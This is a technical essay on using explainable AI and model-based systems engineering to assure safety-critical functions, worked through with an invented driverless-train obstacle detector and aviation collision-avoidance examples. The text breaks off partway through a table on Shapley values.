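# Explainable AI and model-based systems engineering for assuring vital functions in safety-critical systems

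## Vital functions, learned models and the two engineering tools

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) techniques give people information about why a machine-learning system produced an output, or how it behaves in general. Model-based systems engineering (MBSE) is a way of designing complex machines that records the design in linked, machine-readable models instead of separate documents. The two developed in different professions, but both are relevant when engineers want to use software that learned its behaviour from data for part of a safety-critical job, such as spotting a person on a railway line.

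The subject raises two main questions, which people often confuse. One is whether explanations help to certify such a function, which means convincing an independent body that it meets its requirements. The other is whether explanations help the machine's operators make safer decisions. A technique could do well at supporting certification but badly at helping operators, or the reverse.

### What makes a function vital

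The word "vital" comes from railway signalling, and the track circuit is a simple example of what it means. A small current runs through the rails of a stretch of track and keeps a relay, an electrically operated switch, energised. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles short the two rails together, so the relay drops and the signal guarding that stretch turns red. The relay also drops if a rail breaks, a wire comes loose or the power fails, so most failures turn the signal red just as a train would.

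eCFR's *Rules, Standards, and Instructions Governing the Installation, Inspection, Maintenance, and Repair* (1968), the continuously updated online edition of the US federal signalling rules, requires railroads to build and maintain track circuits so that a resistance of 0.06 ohm across dry rails is enough to drop the relay. It also requires that a failed lamp never make a signal less restrictive than intended. Engineers call such equipment fail-safe. The November 2024 draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the European standard for safety-related signalling electronics, defines the term as able to enter or stay in a safe state after a failure.

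IEEE's *Standard for Verification of Vital Functions in Processor-Based Systems* (2000) covers the verification of safety-critical functions that must be fail-safe, which is the narrow, railway sense of "vital function". The standard has been inactive since 7 November 2019 under an administrative process for standards that go ten years without a revision, so its status is little evidence of whether engineers still accept its methods. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the US rail regulator, still listed it among acceptable verification standards in June 2026. The term "vital" also remains in use, as in IEEE's (2021) recommended practice for "vital computers" on trains and beside the track.

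FRA's definitions for processor-based train control include "safety-critical" but not "vital function". A function is safety-critical if safety depends on its correct performance, or if its incorrect performance, including a failure to act, could cause a hazardous condition or allow one that the function was meant to prevent.

In the wider sense, which also applies to cars, aircraft and medical devices, a vital function is any function whose failure can directly create danger. It does not have to be fail-safe, because some systems have no safe state. A train can usually be made safe by stopping it, but an aircraft in flight has no such safe state, so its vital functions have to keep working.

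### How engineers assure a conventional function

One simple vital function is preventing a train from pulling away with a door open. Engineers start from the hazard, in this case a moving train with an open door. FRA defines a hazard as "an existing or potential condition that can result in an accident". Engineers record the hazard in a hazard log and write a safety requirement to address it, for instance that traction power stays off unless every door is closed and locked.

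The design must then meet that requirement. One solution is to wire a switch on each door into a single loop, so that a broken wire looks the same as an open door. Software may read the loop and release the motors, and a reviewer can point to the lines of code that do so. Verification then checks that the result of each development phase fulfils the requirements set at the start of that phase. FRA describes this as checking "whether the product was built correctly". Validation checks whether it was the right product to build.

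All this evidence goes into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. CENELEC uses the older name "safety case" and defines it more narrowly, as a documented demonstration that the product complies with its specified safety requirements. The difference matters because a product can comply with every specified requirement and still be dangerous if the requirements leave something out. For train doors, the requirements are few and engineers know them well.

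Certification is the last step, in which an authority or independent body formally confirms that the stated requirements are met. In the United States, the railroad prepares a Product Safety Plan for each processor-based signalling product. It includes the hazard log, a list of every function that protects safety, a document on how the architecture satisfies the safety requirements, a risk assessment, and the results of verification and validation. The plan must establish with "a high degree of confidence" that the product will not raise risk above its previous level. New kinds of train control need FRA's approval before they enter service. FRA can require an assessment by a third party independent of the supplier, and it can reopen an approval if service experience shows that an assumption was wrong.

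Computers have made this process harder once already. A signalling relay is safe because of its physical construction, but a microprocessor has no comparable property, and a faulty one may produce any output. Engineers responded by changing the system architecture, and eCFR lists five accepted concepts. These include "checked redundancy", in which two or more identical units run identical software and compare results, and "N-version programming", in which independent teams write separate programs for the same job. If the results disagree, the system goes to a known safe state. These arrangements work because someone has specified the correct result and because a fault usually makes the results disagree.

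### What changes when the behaviour comes from data

As an invented example, a driverless train carries passengers on a regional line that is mostly unfenced. A forward-facing camera feeds a detector that marks people, vehicles and large objects in the image and gives each mark a confidence score. When a mark lies in the train's path, ordinary software commands the brakes. Conventional equipment still enforces signals and speed limits. A supervisor in a control centre oversees several trains, receives the camera image whenever one of them brakes for an obstacle, and decides whether it may move again.

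Stopping for an obstacle is a vital function, and the detector performs part of it. If it misses a person, the train keeps going. The detector can also mistake a shadow for a person and make the train brake unnecessarily, which may throw standing passengers to the floor and, if it happens often, leads the supervisor to dismiss alarms.

The detector is a learned model, so its behaviour comes from fitting to data rather than from rules that people wrote, as a conventional program's does. Its makers collect pictures, label the people in them and run an algorithm that adjusts millions of numerical weights until the outputs match the labels well enough.

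Engineers can still complete the first steps of the assurance process for a learned model. They can name the hazard and write the requirement that the train shall brake for any person on the track. The difficulty is in designing a function to meet that requirement, because CENELEC defines a function as something with "a defined output in response to a defined input", and nobody can define "a person" in pixels. *No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023), a position paper from the French research institute CEA List, identifies the same problem. It argues that engineers can justify any value in a conventional program by the requirement that produced it. They generally cannot do this for a neural network's hyper-parameters, the settings that developers choose before training, because no usable trace exists and nobody has stated the expected function formally. This applies even more to the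 weights, which no person chose.

So no line of code connects the requirement to the component, and a reviewer who reads every weight will learn almost nothing about how the detector responds to people. FRA also wants software assessments to show, with high confidence, that developers have found and corrected all defects, but a detector with a known miss rate has errors that nobody can correct one at a time.

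The remaining option is to test the component as a whole, but this would take a very long time. Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need that chance to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/λ failure-free hours. CENELEC sets the boundary of its least demanding class, basic integrity, at 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. Showing by testing alone that a function does better than this would take some 300,000 failure-free hours, or 34 years of non-stop running by one train. The test conditions would also have to resemble real service, and retraining the model would cast doubt on the earlier results.

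That last condition is why engineers define an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system or a learned component is meant to work. In railways, a Product Safety Plan already has to describe the product's intended operations, including speeds, traffic density and operating rules. For a camera, the description must also cover light, weather, curves, background and perhaps what track workers wear. The ODD for the invented train might be daylight, in dry weather or light rain. Terrier treats the ODD as a key to writing any formal specification for such a component. The ODD also defines the conditions under which a test result is meaningful.

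Traditional architectural defences such as redundancy and diversity give limited protection against the errors of learned detectors. Two identical units running the same detector will miss the same person, so comparing their outputs will not reveal the error. Detectors developed by separate teams are better, but both may perform poorly in snow if both teams trained on summer images. FRA does not allow a safety analysis to treat failures as independent where a common failure mode exists.

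Fail-safe design runs into a deeper problem. The US rules set out a "closed loop principle": a system must confirm that every condition for letting a train proceed is present, and must keep confirming it, so that safety never hangs on some decision being made in time. An obstacle alarm works the other way round, since silence means go. Designers can reverse it and demand a continuous "track clear" message, which takes care of a dead camera or a frozen computer. It does nothing about a detector in perfect working order that looks at a person and reports a clear track. (FRA permits departures from the principle if the safety plan gives the reasons and the alternative protection.)

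Some learned models do have a mathematical specification. Terrier's example is the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, where engineers can in theory prove that the network meets its specification, though the computation grows very quickly. Without a specification, formal analysis can still prove that outputs stay stable under described disturbances, such as a change in brightness. Terrier reports that this kind of analysis, together with property checks, demonstrated the safe operating domain of a system concerned with anchor-line ruptures on offshore platforms, though he gives no figures. The camera detector has no such specification, and proving it stable would not show that it detects people, because a detector that misses the same person at every brightness level is also stable.

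### Model-based systems engineering and SysML

On a document-based project the hazard log may be a spreadsheet, the requirements a long text file and the design a folder of drawings. People keep the cross-references up to date by hand, and over several years of changes some of those references go stale. MBSE replaces this with a system model, a single connected record of functions, components, interfaces, requirements and the links between them. (The vocabulary is unlucky. A system model is the engineers' description of the whole machine; a learned model is one part inside that machine.)

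The most common language for model-based systems engineering is the Systems Modeling Language (SysML), maintained by the Object Management Group, an industry consortium. The original version is graphical, and the second version adds a textual notation and a standard interface for other programs.

Functions describe what the system does, such as "detect open door" or "permit traction". Components are the system's parts, such as door switches, wiring and a traction controller, and they exchange signals or power through interfaces. Trace links connect functions, components and requirements. An engineer can use them to allocate the function "permit traction" to the traction controller, and to record that the door loop satisfies the requirement to keep power off and that a particular test verifies that requirement.

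Engineers split functions up and assigned them to equipment before SysML existed, and the practice does not depend on it. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Communications-Based Train Control (CBTC) System Design and Functional Allocations* (2025) does this for a type of signalling that relies on continuous data communication with trains. It breaks down each protection, operation and supervision function until every subfunction can be assigned to one subsystem. A system model lets engineers query the result. If a supplier changes the door switch, engineers can follow the links from the switch to the requirement, then to the hazard, and back down to the tests they need to repeat. They can also list every safety requirement that has no test.

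A trace link records a claim that a component satisfies a requirement, but doesn't prove it. A reviewer can check the claim for the door loop by following the link into the circuit and seeing that a broken wire cuts the power. The "satisfies" link from the camera detector to "brake for any person on the track" can't be checked this way, because it stops at the edge of the component. The system model can show how a missed person would affect the braking software and the movement of the train, but a different tool is needed to examine the inside of the learned model and explain why the detector missed the person.

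### Explanation methods

An explanation method is any technique that gives people information about why a learned model produced an output or how the model behaves in general. The main kinds differ in the information they provide.

| Kind | What it provides | Example on the train's detector |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | A share of the output for each input, or for each region of an image | A heat map puts most of the "person" score on the legs, or on a signal post beside them |
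| Concept-based | A measure of how much a concept that people can name affects the output | "High-visibility vest" raises the "person" score strongly |
| Counterfactual | A small change to the input that would have changed the output | With a lighter jacket, the missed person would have triggered the brakes |
| Example-based | Cases from the data that the model treats as similar, or that shaped the output | A false alarm comes back with five training pictures of people beside similar posts |
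| Interpretable by design | A model simple enough for people to follow directly | A short decision tree commands braking from an object's height, distance and position |

Occlusion is one of the simplest attribution techniques. An analyst covers one small patch of the picture with grey, runs the detector again and notes how far the "person" score falls. Repeating this for each patch produces a map that shows the largest falls in the brightest colour. The analyst does not change the detector or need access to its weights.

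This procedure can introduce error, because a grey square is unusual on a railway line and the detector may react to the square as well as to the loss of what it covers. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the learned model computes. A heat map that neatly covers a person's outline may persuade a viewer and still be unfaithful. Counterfactuals have a related weakness, because many different changes to a picture can flip the same output, and the method shows only one or a few of them.

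A model that is interpretable by design largely avoids the problem, because the rules people read are the rules it computes with. However, it also needs inputs that people can understand. The decision tree in the table needs an object's height and distance, and on this train another learned model, which nobody can read, would estimate them from the camera image.

Explanations also differ in scope, and which scope is useful depends on who is asking. A heat map or a counterfactual usually explains one output for one picture. Concept-based methods can describe a model's behaviour across a whole class of pictures, and a small decision tree describes all of its own behaviour.

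### Developer, certifier and operator

Terrier divides trust in AI into two viewpoints, use and engineering. The use viewpoint covers explainability to the end user, fairness and social acceptance. The engineering viewpoint covers interpretability, meaning the ability to understand and predict internal behaviour, and Terrier says it predominates when a critical system has to qualify for service. The division is sound but too coarse for vital functions, because the engineering viewpoint groups together the people who built the component and the people who have to judge it, whose interests differ.

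Developers decide what to change. If the train's detector misses people near signal posts, the remedy might be more training pictures, a different camera, a separate sensor or a narrower ODD. Developers have weeks, thousands of pictures and full access to the model, so they can use an explanation method that is often wrong, provided it sometimes points to a fault they can confirm by other means.

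A certifier decides whether the evidence supports the claim, for the whole ODD and for years of service. A wrong explanation does more harm here because it may support a false claim. A heat map for one picture is weak evidence about the next, and a supplier could, without being dishonest, choose the maps that look sensible. The certifier needs to know how often the method is faithful, how the supplier selected the cases, and which statement in the assurance case would no longer be supported if the explanations were wrong.

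The operator decides what to do now. For the invented train, this is the supervisor, who has a stopped train, a picture with a box drawn on it and perhaps half a minute. She needs to tell whether the detector is right this time, which doesn't require understanding it in general. Researchers call it appropriate reliance when people follow a system's correct advice and reject its wrong advice, and overreliance when they follow wrong advice. A faithful explanation can still fail to support appropriate reliance, for example if it makes every alarm look equally convincing or takes longer to read than looking at the track would take.

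The supervisor's display cannot replace the certifier's evidence either. FRA requires a system to operate safely under normal conditions "even in the absence of prescribed operator actions or procedures". A railroad that followed that rule would still have to show that the train stops for people when the supervisor is looking at another screen, even if it gave her the best explanations available.

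## How explanations are linked to a system model

Safety assessors depend on trace links, but when a link ends at a learned model, they cannot usefully read what it leads to. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, describes complete traceability from safety requirements to implementation and test cases as the backbone evidence of a safety case. An explanation method can give assessors a recorded result to review, showing how the learned model reached its outputs. Engineers can then link that result to the requirement it supports and to the hazard behind the requirement.

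Doing so takes seven steps:

1. Identify the vital function and its hazards.
2. Allocate the function to components.
3. Derive the requirements and the ODD of the learned component.
4. State what an explanation must show, and to whom.
5. Run the explanation method on defined cases.
6. Store the result as evidence, with links to a requirement and to a claim in the assurance case.
7. Reopen the claim when the model, the data or the sensor changes.

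This sequence combines several published methods. Detailed procedures exist for analysing hazards, allocating functions, deriving an ODD and keeping evidence in a model. The closest match for the explanation requirement is the argument pattern in Ward and Habli (2020), *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*. The synthesis adds the connection between these methods, in which engineers choose the explanation cases from the ODD and link each result to a hazard, so that a bad result reopens a claim. HiPEAC's *Explainable AI for systems with functional safety requirements* notes a lack of systematic ways to integrate explanation methods into AI-based systems. The European project SAFEXPLAIN works on that gap, and the French programme Confiance.ai approaches it from the systems engineering side, as in Awadid, Robert and Langlois (2024), *MBSE to Support Engineering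 of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems*.

### From hazards to a safety case

*A system-theoretic assurance framework for safety-driven systems engineering* (Ahlbrecht, Sprockhoff and Durak, 2024), from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), combines a system's design, safety analysis and safety argument in one SysML model. Its example is an aircraft collision avoidance system, which monitors nearby traffic and advises the pilot to manoeuvre.

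The safety analysis is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which covers accidents caused by poor interactions and incomplete specifications as well as by broken parts. Analysts list the losses to prevent and the hazards that could cause them. They then draw a control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback they receive. In the aircraft example, sensors report the positions of both aircraft, the system issues an advisory, and the pilot steers. For each command, or control action, the analysts ask when giving or withholding it would be unsafe. They write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe control action could arise, and choose a mitigation for each scenario.

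One unsafe control action is to give no advisory when another aircraft is on a collision course. Ahlbrecht and colleagues describe two ways this could happen even when every part works. The designers may have assumed that pilots react faster than they do, so the advisory comes too late. Or the pilot may have misunderstood the system and therefore selected the wrong operating mode. A possible mitigation for this second case is to show the pilot which mode is active.

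The safety argument uses goal structuring notation (GSN), which shows an argument as a tree. Goals are claims, and strategies explain how smaller goals support a larger one. Context entries point to the relevant parts of the design or analysis, while assumptions and justifications record what is taken for granted and why. In the DLR framework, each stage of the safety analysis has its own level in the tree. The train column in the table is invented.

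| Level | What the argument covers | Collision avoidance system | Driverless train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses | An aircraft is lost in a traffic accident | A train kills a person on the track |
| 2 | Hazards | Two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation | The train moves towards a person without braking |
| 3 | Control actions | Advisory to the pilot | Brake command |
| 4 | Unsafe control actions | No advisory on a collision course | No brake command with a person ahead |
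| 5 | Loss scenarios | The pilot has selected the wrong mode | The detector misses the person |
| 6 | Mitigations | The system shows its mode | Training and checks of the detector across its ODD |

A script generates the first version of this tree from the safety analysis. It works down one branch at a time and creates a goal, a strategy, context, assumptions and justifications for each item. Other scripts check for gaps. For instance, the strategy of preventing unsafe advisories fails if the analysts have overlooked any, so the framework requires a peer review of the list, and the tool displays an error until someone records that the review was done. When Ahlbrecht and colleagues deleted the unsafe control actions from one context entry, the tool flagged the empty entry.

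These checks are better at finding missing work than wrong work. An engineer decides whether a justification is good enough and sets a field to "true", which the tool accepts. Ahlbrecht and colleagues warn that automation may create a false sense of confidence, and that a systematically generated safety case can still contain an insufficient argument. They demonstrated their approach on only one simplified system and did not compare it with engineers writing a safety case by hand.

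The framework has no step for explanation methods. If the detector missed a person, that would be a loss scenario like any other and would require a mitigation. The engineers would still have to decide what evidence about the detector could support that mitigation.

### Dividing the function between components

The amount of evidence the detector needs depends on how much of the function it performs. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) compare ways of building a neural network into an aircraft system. In the simplest design, the network works alone and inherits all of the function's safety requirements. They consider this design unlikely to be acceptable for moderate or higher safety requirements, because there is no broadly accepted way to determine the failure rates of learned components.

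Another design adds a monitor that can reject the network's output. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from A, the strictest, to E. Engineers may apply the level A requirements to the monitor, which uses simple technology that is easier to verify, and develop the complex function to level C. However, the monitor has to recognise a bad output, and Fenn and colleagues note that checking whether values lie in a plausible range may not be enough. On the train, a simple monitor could check that the picture is sharp and bright enough, but it would have to be a second detector to check whether a person is in the picture.

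Engineers can look for what the detector might do wrong by using the guidewords that Fenn and colleagues take from an existing method for software hazards: omission, commission, early, late and value. Here, omission means missing a person and commission means raising a false alarm. A late detection leaves too little distance to brake, and a wrong value might place the person on the neighbouring track. Early detection is harmless on the train, although early output matters for aircraft advisories. Fenn and colleagues expect learned components to need further guidewords, which they leave to future work.

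### Deriving the learned component's ODD

The operating conditions of the whole system are a poor specification for the learned component, which receives information about its surroundings only through sensors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for two descriptions, using "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of the learned component alone. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* that carmakers instead use "ODD" for the whole driving system.

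Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, set out a procedure for getting from one to the other. They apply it to PYCASX, an experimental collision avoidance system. The established technology looks up its advisories in precalculated tables that are too large to store easily on certified aircraft computers. PYCASX compresses these tables using two neural networks, one for climbing and descending and one for turning.

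The procedure starts from a concept of operations, a plain-language description of who uses the system, for what, and in which situations. Engineers turn this into a table of conditions, marking each as included or excluded. The table for PYCASX has 37 entries. For example, it marks altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and vertical speeds up to 5,000 feet per minute as included, and adverse weather as excluded. A functional decomposition then shows which functions the networks perform. In PYCASX they only calculate advisories, while conventional components find the other aircraft and announce the advisory to the pilot.

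For each network, the engineers identify which conditions in the table matter to its function. The vertical network needs the flight rules, because these influence how aircraft behave and so which encounters the data should contain, but it doesn't need latitude or longitude. The engineers then convert the conditions into quantities that the network uses. For example, altitude becomes the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. If the aircraft move vertically toward each other at 5,000 feet per minute each, they close at 10,000 feet per minute. The network's look-ahead time is at most 60 seconds, so the ODD covers altitude differences of up to 10,000 feet either way.

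Finally, the engineers add conditions that only matter at the component level. Werner and colleagues found two, satellite positioning error and pilot reaction time. They set the error to none and, in line with earlier research, the reaction time to zero seconds. The resulting ODD for the vertical network has 16 entries, each with room for the data's source and statistical distribution. Most distributions remain blank until engineers collect the data.

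Werner and colleagues judged that they had met eight of the eleven EASA requirements they considered and partly met the other three. The research consortium MLEAP had written an ODD for the same use, but it has only six entries and doesn't specify the type of aircraft, so helicopters could end up in the training data. The table format, however, can't express conditions that depend on each other, such as a speed range that applies only under certain flight rules.

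The same derivation works for the train, this time with two forward cameras. All the figures for the train, here and below, are invented. Camera 1 has a wide view and covers people up to 250 metres away. Camera 2 has a long lens and covers them up to 600 metres. The train runs at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. It takes 2 seconds to process a picture and apply the brakes, then slows at 0.8 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

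d = vt + v²/(2a) = 27.8 × 2 + 27.8²/(2 × 0.8) ≈ 538 metres.

The system-level condition "a person within stopping distance" has to be expressed as something visible in a picture. If the focal length of camera 2 corresponds to 6,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall at the stopping distance of 538 metres is 6,000 × 1.7/538, or about 19 pixels, high. The detector's ODD and its training and test pictures must include people that small. The 19-pixel height can be traced back through the stopping distance to the hazard, so an engineer who changes the brakes can see that the pictures may need to change too.

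### What the explanation must show, and to whom

A safety case for a learned component doesn't have to contain explanations. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system whose learned models do not explain their outputs. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, offers reusable arguments for the safety of learned components more generally. An explanation is worth adding when it addresses a doubt that the other evidence does not resolve, and engineers should write down that doubt before they produce any heat maps.

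The purpose also varies between projects. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, notes that one project may have to explain an accident afterwards for legal reasons, while another cannot permit any accident and needs to predict behaviour.

Suppose the train's assurance case claims that the miss rate measured in tests holds throughout the ODD. That claim could be wrong if the detector has learned a shortcut, such as responding to something that usually appears with people in the pictures. If the test pictures come from the same places as the training pictures, the shortcut will work in the tests too. The certifier therefore needs evidence that the detector responds to the people themselves.

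An explanation requirement turns this into something that engineers can check:

- **Audience and claim:** the certifier, for the claim that the measured miss rate holds throughout the ODD.
- **Method:** occlusion with grey patches.
- **Cases:** 400 pictures with people, drawn at random from each combination of light, weather, distance and background in the ODD.
- **Measure:** the share of attribution that falls on the person.
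- **Threshold:** at least 60% in every case where the detector reports the person.
- **On failure:** reopen the claim and investigate.

For each patch i, let dᵢ be the fall in the "person" score when the analyst covers that patch, counting a rise as zero. The share is then

s = (sum of dᵢ over patches on the person) / (sum of dᵢ over all patches).

The 60% threshold is a judgement. A sensible way to set it would be to deliberately train a second detector to rely on a shortcut, then find a threshold that separates it from a sound one. Without a test like this, a supplier could pick a number that its detector already meets.

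### The train example, worked through

Three of the 400 cases show how the measure behaves. The detector reports a person when its score exceeds 0.50, so it is right in all three.

| Case | Score | Fall on person | Fall on ballast | Fall elsewhere | Share on person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12: pedestrian at a level crossing, overcast | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 80% |
| 87: person on a station track, light rain | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 70% |
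| 141: track worker on fresh ballast, sunshine | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 30% |

Case 141 fails because most of the attribution falls on the ballast, the crushed stone under the track, even though an ordinary test would count the picture as a confident success. The engineers find that most training pictures of track workers come from renewal sites, where the stone is new and pale.

This is still a suspicion, since the grey patches may have caused the effect. The engineers edit the picture so that the worker stands on old, dark ballast, and the score drops from 0.88 to 0.31, too low for the train to have braked. The editing could also have affected the score, so they take 400 new photographs of workers, half on fresh ballast and half on old. The detector misses 2 of 200 on fresh ballast and 22 of 200 on old ballast, or 11%, while the requirement allows 1%.

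The engineers used the explanation to decide where to look, and established the fault with the new photographs. In the system model, case 141 is linked to the explanation requirement, which is linked to the claim that the measured miss rate holds throughout the ODD. That claim supports the mitigation for the loss scenario "the detector misses the person", which leads to the hazard of a train moving towards a person without braking. The claim and the mitigation lose their support until the engineers have dealt with the fault. They might retrain the detector with more varied pictures or exclude lines with old ballast from the ODD, though on most railways the exclusion would leave very few lines in the ODD.

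### Why a pass does not prove safe detection

The retrained detector could pass every case and still miss people, which is the most dangerous error, because the measure covers only the people whom the detector reports. For example, a detector could report 950 out of 1,000 people, place more than 60% of the attribution on the person every time, and miss the other 50.

The share also measures only where the attribution falls, not what the detector recognises there. An orange vest lies inside the worker's outline, so a detector that responds only to vests would score very well on pictures of track workers but miss a child in a grey coat. The share does not measure how strong the response is either. If covering the person lowers the detector's score by 0.09 and covering everything else lowers it by 0.01, the share is 90%, although the detector barely seems to need the person.

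If all 400 randomly chosen cases pass, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that no more than about 3/400, or 0.75%, of similar cases would fail the explanation check. This figure is not the rate at which the system misses people, and it applies only to conditions that the engineers included in the ODD.

Even a perfect record would not show whether an explanation is faithful to the machine-learning model. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) sets out the objection that explanations produced after the fact leave a gap between explanation and model, so an unusual input may look harmless in the explanation and still cause havoc. Some mathematical results also limit what attributions can guarantee. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) found that concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct were still lacking. *The Role of Explainability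 in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) places explanation methods within a safety argument and concludes that they are valuable but not sufficient to assure safety.

A detector can also fail the check without being dangerous, because it may reasonably use a person's shadow or the rail that the person partly hides. The threshold is therefore more useful for deciding which cases to investigate than for deciding whether to accept the detector. Acceptance has to be based mainly on the detector's measured misses, together with any other protection the train has.

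### Storing the evidence and reopening claims

The links achieve little if the attribution shares sit in a spreadsheet that nobody opens again. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes an engineering method and a prototype tool that make such links executable. An entry in the assurance case records an engineering file's location and format, along with a small program that queries the file. The program can act as a validation rule that returns true or false, and the tool marks the part of the argument where a rule fails. Wei and colleagues applied this to an autonomous underwater vehicle, whose assurance case also uses a theorem prover to recheck formal proofs. For the train, the rule might be that every reported person must have a share of at least 60%. Case 141 would fail this rule, and the tool would mark the claim as unsupported even if nobody had noticed the heat map.

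In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) propose a related method for a problem closer to the train's. Their example is a factory vehicle that brakes when its camera detects an obstacle. They turn each piece of evidence into a number or a logical formula and label the parts of the safety argument by meaning. After a change, engineers can query the argument to find evidence that is no longer valid.

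Retraining is the most common change, and opinions differ on how much of the safety case it affects. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a safety case for automated driving in which the claims depend on the perception task rather than the particular component. After retraining, engineers recompute or recheck the lowest-level performance bounds, and the higher-level bounds follow automatically. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is more cautious, calling for regression tests to show that the new version performs as well as the old one, and additional work to show that the change has introduced no unintended behaviour.

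For explanations, the cautious view is the right one. A retrained detector can reach the same miss rate by relying on different features, so an unchanged miss rate doesn't preserve the old attribution results. What survives depends on the change:

| Change | What engineers can keep | What they must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | Hazards, ODD, test pictures, threshold if still suitable | Miss rates and all attribution shares |
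| New camera | Hazards and system-level conditions | Pixel sizes and sensor entries in the ODD, test pictures, all results from them |
| New condition found in service, such as a different vest | Results for the conditions already covered | ODD, new cases for the condition, the claim that the ODD is complete |

The published tools handle changes unevenly. Wei and colleagues list among their contributions automated analysis of how engineering changes affect the assurance case. In the DLR work, a design change can already flag the safety analysis for revision, but Ahlbrecht and colleagues leave linking the revised analysis to the safety case for future work. Christensen and colleagues extend the aviation development process so that teams re-evaluate the learned component using information from operation, though they acknowledge that teams cannot update aircraft hardware iteratively, as they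 can software.

### From a component alert to a functional consequence

The system model can also help the supervisor in the control centre, who has little use for attribution shares. Suppose low sun shines into the long lens and her screen shows "low confidence in camera 2". To interpret this, she needs to know which camera that is, the other camera's range and how fast the train is going, all of which the system model contains.

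Functional failure identification and propagation can link explanations to a system model. Shefa and Topcu (2025) describe this method in *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods*. Engineers map functions to components and give each component normal and faulty states. Rules then determine whether each function is healthy, degraded or lost, and a simulation traces the effects of a fault through the system.

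On the train, low confidence puts camera 2 into a faulty state. The train loses the function "detect people between 250 and 600 metres" and has only camera 1, which has a range of 250 metres. At 100 km/h the train needs 538 metres to stop, so the model outputs "braking distance no longer assured". The model can also calculate that slowing to 65 km/h would fix this, because the same formula then gives a stopping distance of 240 metres, which is within camera 1's range. The message to the supervisor could be: "Camera 2 unreliable. Braking distance not assured above 65 km/h. Train slowing."

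The train slows down automatically, and the message gives the supervisor the reason and stops her from returning it to full speed. An explanation method could add that glare caused the low confidence, which might help her judge how long the restriction will last, but most of the useful content comes from the system model. Experiments are needed to test whether supervisors make better decisions with such a message.

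The translation has limits. Shefa and Topcu note that the method has no formal way to rank risks or estimate how likely a failure is. They also found that there is no universal framework for building safety analysis into MBSE, and that most work on doing so concerns an older technique, failure mode and effects analysis, which looks at components one at a time. A more serious limit for the train is that the chain starts only if something reports a problem, so it does not start when a detector confidently misses a person.

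### When the system model is wrong

Mistakes in the system model carry over to everything derived from it. For example, the ODD by Werner and colleagues assumes a pilot reaction time of zero seconds, although they note that a system has to account for the delay to warn early enough. Two aircraft closing at 10,000 feet per minute lose about 830 feet of vertical separation in five seconds. If engineers build the data on the assumption that pilots respond at once, the network learns advisories that only suit pilots who respond at once. Neither tests on the same data nor an explanation method will reveal this, because the data contain no delayed responses.

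Ahlbrecht and colleagues' safety analysis of a different collision avoidance system lists an inadequate assumption about pilot delay as a loss scenario. The two methods complement each other here because one turns an assumption into a fixed number for the data and the other examines what happens if that number is wrong. Neither guarantees that analysts will identify every assumption. *Towards Closing the Gap between Model-Based Systems Engineering and Automated Vehicle Assurance* (2025), which uses SysML to support traceable safety analysis for automated driving, acknowledges that nobody can capture all relevant scenarios at design time.

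A single error can affect several parts of the model, as the train example shows. The train's ODD includes light rain, but the assumed braking rate of 0.8 metres per second squared might hold only on dry rails. If the rate on wet rails is 0.5, the stopping distance from 100 km/h is 827 metres instead of 538, well beyond the range of camera 2. A person at that distance is 12 pixels high, but the engineers trained and tested the detector only on people of 19 pixels or more. The explanation cases come from the same ODD, so they contain no smaller people either, and all of them can pass. The advice to the supervisor would also be wrong, because the train needs 362 metres to stop from 65 km/h and camera 1 covers only 250. Every trace link in the model would still be complete and consistent, so finding the mistake would take a braking test on wet rails.

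## Mathematical results on what an explanation can guarantee

Occlusion led the engineers of the hypothetical train towards a real fault, but the method did not guarantee that it would. Researchers have tried to get stronger guarantees in two ways. Some derive a formula from properties that a fair attribution should have. This leads to Shapley values, which guarantee very little about how a model behaves. Others prove statements about the learned model itself, for instance that its output cannot change as long as certain inputs stay the same. These proofs give narrow guarantees, and so far only for small images and fairly small networks.

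### Shapley values

In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. In an explanation, the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Let v(S) be the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and let n be the number of inputs. Input i then receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ],

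where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. This is the same as adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order, noting how much the output rises when i joins, and taking the average.

Suppose the train also has a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. For one person on the track, the "person" score is 0 with neither sensor, 0.6 with the camera alone, 0.2 with the lidar alone and 0.9 with both. The average covers only two orders, camera first or lidar first.

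| Order | Camera adds | Lidar adds |
|---|---|---|
| Camera first | 0.6 | 0.3 |
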